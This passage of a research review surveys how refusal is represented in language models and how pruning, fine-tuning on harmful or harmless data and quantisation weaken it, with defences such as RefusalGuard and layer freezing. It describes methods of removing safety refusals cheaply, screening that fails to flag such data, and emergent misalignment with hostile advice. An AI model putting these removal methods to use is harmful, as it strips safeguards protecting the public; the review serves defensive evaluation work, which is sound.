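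Models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusals of requests for help with crimes, requests with missing information and questions that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet strengthening almost any of the 11 made the models refuse nearly all requests, including harmless ones. The refusals differed in style, with some directions producing moral objections and others a terse statement of confusion. Suppressing the safety direction removed safety refusals but left about 30 to 50% of the refusals of incomplete or impossible requests. This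 suggests that a single direction describes refusal in general poorly, although it is a decent approximation for whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Joad and colleagues also cite work by Kissane and others, who found that pretrained models already refuse to a substantial extent and that refusal directions transfer between these models and their chat versions. Refusal training may largely strengthen an existing pattern, which would help explain why such a small change can produce refusal.

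Recognising harm appears to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes experiments in which Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. According to *HARC* (2026), the directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, near the output. A model that no longer refuses may therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones quite well.

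The refusal direction is also linked to the opening tokens. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) translated the direction into the words it makes more likely, which in Gemma included "Regret" and "Alas". Intervening along the direction made Qwen3 and Gemma open with a refusing word every time. In the invented example, this corresponds to increasing the lead that refusing has over complying. However, part of the evidence comes from factual quizzes, where declining to answer has little to do with harm.

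### A small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated how many weights refusal needs in two Llama-2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They scored every weight twice, once for its importance to refusing harmful requests and once for its importance to following ordinary instructions. They then picked out the weights that mattered for refusal but not much for ordinary instructions.

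In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, down from 58%. In a second analysis, each weight matrix was split into a sum of simple patterns called ranks, which are also the units that LoRA adds. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, had a similar effect.

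The 3% is the share of weights that someone can remove without much other damage. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for refusal, without first setting aside those that also served ordinary instructions, accuracy dropped to about 35%. The weights that matter most for refusing are evidently used for other tasks too, so refusal probably uses much more than 3% of the weights.

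More recently, Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, applied a related method with phones and other local hardware in mind. They tested only Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model and one of the two that Wei and colleagues had used. It takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. The table shows the effects of removing different shares of its weights.

| Weights removed | Harmful requests not refused | Accuracy on general tests |
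|---|---|---|
| 2.95% | 91% | 47.1% |
| 1.87% | 86% | 49.7% |
| 0.23% | 58% | 51.3% |
| 0.19% | 53% | 51.6% |
| 0.04% | 20% | 52.0% |

The unmodified model scored 52.2% on the general tests. The 0.19% all came from one type of weight matrix, so the weights that matter specifically for refusal seem to be unevenly spread. Still, 0.19% of 7 billion is about 13 million weights. Karamat and Chamon wanted to study hardware faults that corrupt a model in memory, but they only simulated these by editing the weights, and they say a practical fault attack would need to change far fewer.

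The study has other weaknesses. Karamat and Chamon count a request as not refused if the reply lacks certain stock phrases, so gibberish from a damaged model would count too. With 100 test requests, the difference between 53% and 58% could easily be chance. They don't report how often the unmodified model failed to refuse, although Wei and colleagues' figure of zero for the same model suggests that this matters little. More seriously, they didn't remove 13 million random weights for comparison, leaving that to future work. Their result partly replicates the earlier one, but it provides little evidence about the models people now run on phones.

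*Perturbation Probing* (2026) did make the random comparison, on a more recent small model, Qwen3-4B. Silencing 50 selected neurons (units within a layer that each combine many weights) reduced the lead of refusing tokens over complying ones by 64%, while silencing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. This is good evidence that part of refusal is localised. But a model can lose most of this lead without losing most of its refusals. For example, cutting the invented lead of 2.0 by 64% leaves 0.72, which still gives a 67% chance of refusing.

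### From localised to fragile

Wei and colleagues froze the weights that refusal depends on, but fine-tuning still removed most of the refusals, even with about two-thirds of the model's weights frozen. They suggest that refusal may break easily because it depends on so few weights, but this result is evidence against that being the main reason. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original mechanism. That fits with the importance of the opening tokens, because changing any set of weights that can shift those tokens towards complying is enough, whether or not those weights contributed to refusal before.

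Refusal can also be localised without being especially fragile. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examined ten models that handle both text and images, and found 48 to 130 neurons in each that supported refusal, about 0.01% of the total. Removing them lowered refusal by only 9 to 33%. Repeated searches found backup neurons that the dominant ones had masked. In Qwen2.5-VL, the first round found 76 neurons, the next 22 and the last 7. Even the measured drop in refusal may overstate the effect, because removing a neuron might change only how a model words its refusals.

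The redundancy of a model's refusal mechanisms seems to depend on training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to have more redundant refusal mechanisms. Removing the safety neurons from these models reduced their accuracy on harmless tasks much more than it did in the original versions. This gives some protection, because anyone who removed refusal this way would end up with a worse model, though other methods might do less damage.

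Some evidence counts against the idea that safety is localised in the weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They found that the main directions of the weight change between each pretrained model and its aligned version were not specific to safety. Further training along those directions was unusually effective at teaching mathematics, and equally effective at teaching harmful behaviour. Filtering them out of training on mixed data reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found a similar entanglement at the level of neurons. Silencing safety-critical neurons lowered mathematics accuracy by 18.19%, compared with 7.32% for random ones.

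These results are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues, who looked for weights that someone can remove with little loss of the model's other abilities. A model can have such weights without having a region that handles only safety, which is what Ponkshe and colleagues looked for. Harmful and harmless requests can also activate broadly the same parts of a model, as Ponkshe and colleagues found, while their average activations still differ along one direction.

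The localisation of refusal therefore looks like weak evidence that it is fragile. A better explanation is that refusal is easier to remove than to protect. Removing it only requires changing how the model begins its response, and many changes to the weights can do that. Protecting it requires blocking all of those changes while still allowing useful learning in the same weights.

### Knowledge of dangerous subjects

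The experiments on refusal show that general knowledge survives, and knowledge about pathogens or explosives probably does too. But MMLU and GSM8K don't test that specialist knowledge in any depth, and neither does an attack success rate. One of Arditi and colleagues' examples of a successful attack is an invented article about a president's heroin habit, which takes no expertise to write. Their judge, Llama Guard 2, labelled replies as safe or unsafe without checking whether they were correct. Wei and colleagues, like Karamat and Chamon, only checked whether refusal phrases were absent. A small model could fulfil 90% of harmful requests by these measures and still give useless answers to the difficult ones.

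Removing refusal doesn't give a model knowledge it never learned. If the model did learn a subject, its test scores may show this even with refusal intact. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds that requiring a single-letter answer suppresses refusal on WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Meta used on Muse Glimmer. A model can therefore score high on WMDP and still refuse the same questions when they are open-ended. The score gives a better idea of what the weights contain than the refusal rate does.

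These studies also don't show that dangerous knowledge occupies its own small set of weights, which a maker could delete before release. They searched for the weights behind refusal, and knowledge could be stored quite differently. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, accepts that some refusal behaviour is modular, but says the evidence does not establish that post-training leaves a model's core reasoning untouched.

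## How fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal in three situations. Someone may train a model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, usually to remove refusal. A developer may train it on harmless data, such as maths problems or customer questions, and weaken refusal by accident. Training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow subject can also change how it behaves on subjects the training didn't cover. Researchers largely agree about the effect of harmful examples, but their results for harmless data conflict.

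Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a handful of harmful requests and answers. They then gave it 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each reply for harm from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 50%, and to 80% with more examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's paid service, the share rose from 1.8% to around 90%. Training on a popular set of harmless instructions also raised it, to 16.1% for Llama and 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, credit Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish with showing in 2023 that LoRA was enough to undo refusal in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The 2024 studies of opening tokens and safety-critical weights used smaller Llama 2 models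 to investigate why refusal was so easy to undo.

The finding about harmful examples has held up well on newer models, but the finding about harmless data has held up less consistently. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attack success rose in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on maths, sentiment or code data, and rose further when the training data included harmful samples. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) still says that training for a specialist field often substantially lowers the refusal rate. But two broader comparisons found little change on average.

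### Training on harmful examples

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) tested five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was trained with ordinary LoRA on a very small set of synthetic harmful examples, then tested on three public collections of harmful requests. Gemma 2 2B had an attack success rate of 71 to 78%, depending on the collection, and a refusal rate of 22 to 29%. The other four models had attack success rates of 68 to 79%.

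The attack success and refusal rates add up to 100% throughout these results, so each can be calculated from the other. A useless reply must have counted as either a refusal or a success. Asif and Amiri give a starting rate only for Llama 3.1 8B, where attack success was about 7% before training. It is therefore uncertain how far refusal fell in the Gemma and Qwen models, though they all ended up complying with most harmful requests.

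Lee and colleagues used more examples, though still very few for fine-tuning, and removed nearly all refusal. Their six main models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, refused at least 91% of harmful requests before training and 6% or fewer afterwards. Llama Guard 3 labelled 84 to 98% of the trained models' replies unsafe. Refusal also fell in two smaller models, from at least 93% to 9% or less in the original Gemma 2B and from at least 99% to 1% in Phi-3-mini. Lee and colleagues excluded Mistral-7B because it refused only 16 to 18% of requests before training.

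Weakening a model's refusals through fine-tuning takes little money or skill. Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training for less than a dollar, though they estimate that developers use thousands or even millions of examples to train a model for safety. Anyone who can fine-tune a small open-weight model for an ordinary purpose has the skills to weaken its refusals.

Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service can screen their customers' data, but nobody screens the data when people train downloaded weights on their own machines. In 2023, OpenAI's screening flagged none of Qi and colleagues' harmful training examples, although GPT-4 classified all of them as harmful when the researchers tested it. The researchers also removed refusal by training on examples with no harmful content, and none of the screening tools they tried, including GPT-4, flagged those examples. Screening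 therefore can't reliably separate deliberate removal of refusal from ordinary customisation.

### Training on harmless data

Asif and Amiri found that training on harmless data also weakened refusal substantially. After LoRA training on school maths problems, attack success rates were 39 to 46% in Gemma 2 2B and 34 to 39% in Llama 3.1 8B. Training Llama on medical questions or general instructions produced rates of 33 to 40%. If these figures are typical, a developer who fine-tunes a small model on school maths could unknowingly remove nearly a third of its refusals.

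Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained the same Llama model on the same collection of maths problems, also with LoRA, and found almost no loss. They tested four models on 1,840 harmful requests and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies. The table shows the share of replies it labelled harmful for the version of each model that did best at its training task.

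| Model | Harmful replies before training | After maths training | After science training | Maths accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 9.7%, 35.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 57.7%, 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 45.9%, 68.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 44.4%, 76.8% |

Only the 1-billion-parameter Llama became more harmful on average across the training tasks. Qwen3 4B started out much more harmful than the others, and maths training made it safer.

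The studies probably disagree partly because they define failure differently. Asif and Amiri count every reply that isn't a refusal as a success, while Llama Guard can label a reply safe even if it doesn't refuse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured both harmfulness and compliance in models trained on general instructions, and compliance was generally higher. In the 1-billion-parameter model, replies often became less harmful while compliance rose.

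Results also depend on the choice of test requests. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one collection of requests and less safe on another. The timing of the test matters too, because harmfulness tended to rise early in training and then fall. These differences could account for some of the gap between 7% and 34 to 39%, but the gap is very large for the same model and the same kind of data, and neither paper explains it.

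The judge is sometimes wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained models on multiple-choice science questions, which are answered with a single letter. The share of replies labelled harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in Qwen3 4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% in Qwen3 8B. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the models often answered harmful requests with a single letter too, and that Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The measured loss of safety was therefore partly a loss of the ability to write sentences.

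*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with three other light fine-tuning methods. IA3 learns multipliers that scale some of the model's internal values. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning leave the model's weights unchanged and learn a string of artificial tokens to place before the user's text. The researchers used each method to fine-tune Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on harmless conversations, then tested the fine-tuned models on Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

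Across 235 fine-tuned versions, the share of safe replies fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, or about eight or nine of the 330 instructions, a drop that was not statistically significant. The effect differed clearly between methods. LoRA and IA3 mostly preserved safety or slightly improved it, while the two methods that learn artificial tokens tended to reduce it. One of them, P-tuning, lowered safety in all 11 categories of harm. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that these tokens may bypass the model's safeguards because they change its input directly. LoRA is far more common, accounting for 96% of the nearly 50,000 adapters whose settings they collected from Hugging Face, the main public library of models.

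The choice of model mattered as much as the method. Llama barely changed and Qwen improved slightly. Only Gemma declined significantly on average, and it started with 92% of its replies safe. Mistral varied most, but its makers had released it without specific safety training, and only 55% of its replies were safe at the start. In a smaller follow-up with programming data, overall safety fell significantly, but it did not differ significantly from that of matching versions trained on conversations.

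The studies disagree about which categories of harmful request fine-tuning affects most. Qi and colleagues found that malware was among the categories where refusal weakened most consistently, but it was the only category where Taraghi and colleagues found a significant improvement.

Fine-tuning does sometimes weaken refusal by accident, but Asif and Amiri's figures look high beside the others and shouldn't serve as a general estimate. The two studies that found little average change both judged replies with versions of Llama Guard, which might miss some harmful compliance, but Taraghi and colleagues rechecked a selection of replies with GPT-4.1 and got similar results. If a model refused well beforehand and is fine-tuned with LoRA, its refusal seems more likely to change slightly than to collapse. A developer still has to test the particular model before and after training, and read some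 of the replies, because an average over 235 versions is a poor guide to any one of them.

### Narrow training with wide effects

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Betley and others trained models to write insecure code. Those models then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Gulati and Raval (2026) build on this work in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, looking for the same effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small model that handles both images and text.

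Researchers trained a vision-language model on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. Then they asked it general questions about 250 everyday photographs and gave it 150 text prompts on other subjects. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and they kept the worst of three replies to each question. The average score on the photographs was 70.7, up from 1.4 before training. The average on text alone was 41.2, so a developer who tested only text would have underestimated the change.

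Replies about ordinary photographs also contained stereotypes, so some of the spread may partly be the model repeating, on new pictures, what it had learned. This explains the results on text prompts less well. The damage was also hard to undo. Another round of training, on about 2,000 safe examples from a different subject, reduced the score on photographs only to 40.8.

The experiment measured misalignment, not refusal, so a model could score badly and still decline to help with a crime. It also covered only one model, and the training data was openly harmful within its narrow subject. A developer with clean data has little reason to expect the same result. The more realistic risk is a data set containing some abusive material that nobody noticed.

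### Why so little training is enough

The training loss pushes up each target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token, so the push is strongest for unlikely tokens.

If a model has an 88% chance of opening with a refusal when it receives a harmful request, and a training example complies instead, p for that opening is 0.12 and the push is 0.88. Once the reply has started to comply, the model might already give the next words a probability of 0.9, so the push is only 0.1. The opening therefore changes first, and the rest of the reply tends to follow it because refusal in most models is shallow.

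Fine-tuning on harmless data changes how the model begins its replies much less than harmful data does, since the model already answers harmless requests. But every example still trains it to start answering immediately, with no refusals in the data to counteract this, and the same weights also produce the openings of its replies to harmful requests.

Qi and colleagues tested how much this absence matters by adding refusals of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo's fine-tuning data. When they added as many refusals as there were harmful examples, the share of worst-rated replies fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. For the harmless instructions, adding refusals lowered the share from 31.8% to about 20%, and quadrupling the number of refusals did not lower it further. Before fine-tuning, the shares were 1.8% and 5.5%, respectively. The lack of refusals in the new data seems to explain much of the loss of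 refusal after harmful training, but less of it after harmless training.

Asif and Amiri looked for the damage in the model's activations. Refusal in Llama 3.1 8B depends on a small group of directions, and they measured how strongly harmful requests activated four of them as unprotected fine-tuning went on. The strength fell by 32%, while attack success rose from 7% to 41%. They also measured what they call interference, which compares the part of each training change that lies along the refusal directions with the whole change:

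interference = |change along the refusal directions| / |whole change|

The ratio rose from 0.12 to 0.46. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a change in a random direction would give a ratio of about √(4 / 4,096), or 0.03. Fine-tuning evidently altered the refusal directions far more than chance would predict.

The models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones after the models had lost their refusals. Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the version that had lost its refusals. Across the six models, the probes had a probability of between 0.75 and 0.995 of scoring a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Pretrained models with no refusal training separated the requests almost as well, so this ability seems to come from pretraining. Consistent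 with this, Asif and Amiri found that after harmful training, replies from Gemma 2 2B still scored 0.84 out of 1 for showing awareness that a request was harmful, even though most of them complied.

To find where refusal broke down, Lee and colleagues ran the original and retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B side by side and copied the original's activations into the retrained model, one layer at a time. Copying at the early layers did little. Copying at later layers, from about the middle of the model's 32 onwards, restored refusal, even though retraining had changed those layers too. The obvious defence was therefore to freeze the first 18 layers during training.

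The defence failed in all six models. When the researchers repeated the harmful training with those layers frozen, Llama 3.1 refused at most 1% of requests, and the point where copying restored refusal moved up to layer 27 or 28. Wei and colleagues had earlier got a similar result when they froze safety-critical weights in Llama 2, and suspected that fine-tuning created new pathways. The shift in Llama 3.1 is better evidence for this, because it shows that the damage occurs in different layers when training can't change the original ones.

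Freezing did make the replies less harmful. The share of replies that were neither refusals nor counted as unsafe rose from 7% to 30%, and two-thirds of those replies contained a legal or ethical warning. A test that measured only refusals would have missed this improvement.

### Keeping refusal during fine-tuning

Asif and Amiri's own method, RefusalGuard, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small edits to the activations. It adds a penalty for edits that move along the refusal directions:

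total loss = task loss + λ × (squared size of the change along the refusal directions)

A larger λ protects refusal more but further restricts what the model can learn. The table compares RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA after training on the harmful examples. Each range spans the results on the three collections of harmful requests.

| Model | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Maths accuracy, LoRA | Maths accuracy, RefusalGuard |
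|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 70.6–78.0% | 1.9–6.7% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.5–74.0% | 1.3–3.0% | 70.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0–75.0% | 0.9–2.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0–79.0% | 1.1–2.8% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.5–76.0% | 0.8–1.8% | 78.0% | 69.0% |

Refusal survived almost completely, but maths accuracy was 9 to 10 points lower. When the training data was harmless, accuracy on the task the model was learning was only 1.7 to 3.7 points lower than with LoRA, and attack success stayed between 3.5% and 7%.

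When Asif and Amiri raised λ from zero in Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal directions shifted less and attack success fell steadily from 41% to 7%. This supports the explanation behind the method, that disturbing these directions causes at least some of the loss of refusal, more strongly than a simple correlation would.

The accuracy figures may be unreliable. Asif and Amiri describe exact match as a stricter measure than accuracy, so it should never be higher, but on the maths test it is higher for every model and method. This problem may not affect the attack success rates, but it would be good for another group to repeat the experiment.

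Freezing layers can also protect refusal when harmful examples get into the training data by accident. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, freezing kept the refusal rate between 74% and 92% when 5% of the training examples were harmful, and the model still learned its task. When 15% were harmful, the refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14%. Both methods work only if the person training the model uses them, so they don't stop someone who wants to remove refusal from an open-weight model.

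### Whether small models lose refusal more easily

Model size offers hardly any protection against deliberate removal of refusal. In Asif and Amiri's results, the larger model in each family had an attack success rate only 2.5 to 4 points lower than the smaller one. That gap could reflect a difference in how well the models refused before training, which the paper doesn't report for those families. Lee and colleagues reduced refusal almost to zero in models with 2 billion parameters and in one with 14 billion, so size could have made little difference there. GPT-3.5 Turbo is presumably much larger than Llama-2-7B, but it lost more of its refusal in Qi and colleagues' main tests.

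There is less evidence on accidental loss of refusal. The smallest model in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, with 1 billion parameters, was the only one that became more harmful on average, and the two largest were about as harmful after training as before. But this is only one model, most of the changes were only a point or two, and Qwen3 4B became safer after most kinds of training. Taraghi and colleagues tested no models below 7 billion parameters, but they found large differences between models of about the same size. This suggests that the original safety training matters more than the parameter count, at least in the range they tested.

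*Refusal Steering* (2025) gives one reason to suspect that removing one kind of refusal is more likely to weaken others in small models than in large ones. The researchers adjusted models' activations, without fine-tuning, to stop them declining political questions. An 80-billion-parameter model kept 99% of its refusals of harmful requests. In two 4-billion-parameter models, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell to 78% and 55%. The researchers think that small models represent different kinds of refusal in much the same way, which makes it hard to remove one kind and leave another. If fine-tuning works similarly, training a small model to stop refusing harmless questions could also make it refuse fewer harmful ones. None of these studies tested that directly.

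### Whether usefulness falls too

Ordinary fine-tuning usually makes a model better at its task, whether or not it weakens refusal. Llama 3.2 1B's score on maths problems rose from 9.7% to 35.8%, while its share of harmful replies rose by less than two percentage points. The clearest exception is training on one-letter answers, which can leave a model unable to answer other requests properly. Taraghi and colleagues also excluded 19 of their 264 fine-tuned versions because conversation quality had dropped so far.

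The models remained fairly capable after harmful training, though they may have lost some ability. The five that Asif and Amiri trained with LoRA scored between 66% and 78% on school maths. The paper gives no scores from before training, and scores from other studies are a poor substitute. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured only 45.9% for the unaltered Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems, while Asif and Amiri's version scored 76.0% after harmful training. A handful of harmful examples can't have taught the model that much arithmetic, so the two groups must have run or marked the test differently.

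Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model for more passes through harmless instructions did not always make it more harmful. They suggest that the model fitted its training data so closely that it became worse at answering harmful requests as well. Such overfitting could also limit the harm done by careless retraining of a small model.

Someone who removes refusal on purpose cares more about whether the model's answers to harmful requests are any good. In Asif and Amiri's tests of Gemma 2 2B after harmful training, 62 to 65% of replies received the highest or nearly the highest rating for harm. These ratings reflect how harmful a reply appears to a judge, not whether its instructions would work.

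## How much refusal changes when a model is quantised

Quantisation is supposed to shrink a model's file without changing how the model behaves. Ferrara points out in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026) that makers evaluate a model at full precision and rarely recheck the compressed build that most people use. Researchers who have rechecked disagree about how much refusal changes. Most find that rounding to about 4 bits changes refusal rates by a few percentage points on average, and that a few models lose much more. One audit reports falls of more than 60 points in a model that another audit found almost unchanged at 4 bits.

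### The common formats

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. Its k-quants divide the weights into small blocks with their own scales and give some weight matrices more bits than others. In the name Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits per weight and the M means a medium mix of precisions. The actual average is about 4.85, according to Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*. SitePoint describes Q4_K_M as the dominant GGUF format for running models wholly or partly on the CPU.

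AWQ, or activation-aware weight quantisation, is more common on graphics processors. It passes sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most, then scales them up before rounding. In the earlier example, rounding a weight of 0.234 to the nearest 0.1 gave an error of 0.034. If AWQ first doubles that weight to 0.468, it rounds to 0.5. The model halves the result when it runs, which gives 0.25 and an error of 0.016.

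GPTQ also uses sample text. It rounds a few weights at a time and adjusts the ones it hasn't yet rounded, so that each layer's output stays as close as possible to the original. Both methods use about 4 bits per weight. NF4, a third 4-bit format, needs no sample text. Its 16 values lie closer together near zero, where most weights are.

All of these methods round the weights of a finished model, whereas Apple used quantisation-aware training for its 2-bit model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) cites two studies in which quantisation-aware training weakened safety more than rounding alone did. This is plausible because quantisation-aware training is a form of further training and could weaken refusal as fine-tuning does.

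### Good text, fewer refusals

The most alarming results come from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which tested whether a developer could check the quality of a quantised model's text and skip the safety tests. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters: two sizes of Llama 3.2, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B.

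For each combination, Kadadekar measured text quality, mainly with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with a reference answer. Separate tests measured refusal, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Kadadekar classed a build as a hidden danger if refusal fell by at least 10 points while quality fell by no more than 2 points from the baseline. Nine builds met this definition, with refusal falling by 12 to 68 points, and a tenth narrowly missed it.

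Llama 3.2 1B lost 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, and its text quality score rose by 8 points in both cases. Phi-2 lost 55 points under GPTQ. The falls were smaller in Llama 3.2 3B (21 to 23 points) and Mistral 7B (12 to 16 points). The other two hidden dangers were GGUF builds at very low precision. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and safety under AWQ and GPTQ, so a quality check would have caught those builds.

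| Format | Bits per weight, roughly | Builds compared with a baseline | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal, by judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6.5 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.85 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.5 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | below 3.5 | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |

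The number of bits can't explain this pattern, because Q3_K_S uses fewer bits than AWQ or GPTQ but changed refusal far less. Q4_K_M looks safe by comparison, although one of its six builds failed Kadadekar's full set of safety checks.

The last column uses labels from a judge model, Gemma 3 12B. The falls of 62 and 68 points come from a different measure, which Kadadekar calls direct refusal and seems to base on matching refusal phrases. Those two figures are probably somewhat too high, because by the judge's labels no AWQ build changed by more than 57 points and no GPTQ build by more than 51, but the falls are still very large. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of the replies and agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them, and all ten problem builds stayed in the same categories.

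But the two measures often disagree. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142*, from the project behind Kadadekar's data, reports that they differ by more than 20 points in 23 of the 51 combinations. In the Q4_K_M build of Mistral 7B, the gap is 65 points.

A bigger doubt is that the largest falls in refusal may reflect a change of program as well as a change of format. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in other software. The baseline for the two 7-billion-parameter models was an 8-bit GGUF build. For the smaller models it was a 16-bit version, which Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026) appears to count among the GGUF builds. Programs can differ in how they add chat-format markers to a user's prompt, and a model that receives a prompt without the usual markers may not refuse as it was trained to. It would be strange for rounding alone to raise a model's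 writing quality score by 8 points, so the effect of the program is worth checking.

Even if the largest falls are exaggerated, other evidence supports Kadadekar's main argument. The study compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. In every pair, the two measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others, so no quality score reliably indicated safety. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) also found that 4-bit models fulfilled more unsafe requests and were more deceptive while still following ordinary instructions well.

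### Looking for a warning sign

Kadadekar compared the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds with unquantised versions of the six models to test whether anything inside the models could identify the dangerous builds. In every quantised build, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, whether or not the build had lost its refusals. Changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token didn't identify the dangerous builds either, nor did changes in its general confidence.

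The fourth probe examined neurons that responded very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Quantisation error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in the others, which suggests that rounding disturbs safety-related parts of the model. But this excess error was about the same in dangerous builds as in the rest. With only 17 models to compare, the probes could have missed a moderate relationship, though not one strong enough for a developer to rely on.

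The wording of the refusals was more informative. Dangerous builds tended to lose their stock openings and produce longer, more varied refusals. Kadadekar combined four features into a score:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

Each f is the size of the change in one feature from the baseline, scaled from 0 to 1, and each w is a weight. The features are the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the share of openings that are distinct, how evenly the refusals are spread among openings, and their average length. The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.43. The share of its refusals that used the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and its refusals were 68 tokens longer on average.

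With a cutoff of 0.10, the score flagged all ten problem builds and 12 others among the 45 that had a baseline. But Kadadekar chose the weights and the cutoff using the same 45 builds. Recalculating the weights with each build left out in turn gave the same result, but didn't test the choice of features or the cutoff. The share of distinct openings, one of the features, caught nine of the ten by itself. Kadadekar suggests using the score to decide which builds to test first, and warns that it needs recalibrating for other models and software. The score saves limited work, since a developer has to run harmful prompts through both versions to collect the refusals.

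### Audits that found smaller changes

Prasad and Pal (2026) got a much more reassuring result with one of the same methods in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and used six judge models to label about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which was the least safe to begin with. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

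Prasad and Pal also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At high temperatures, vulnerable models often refused a request on one attempt and answered it on another, even when the average attack success rate changed little. Their measure of this instability reached 53% at a temperature of 1.0. Quantisation and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

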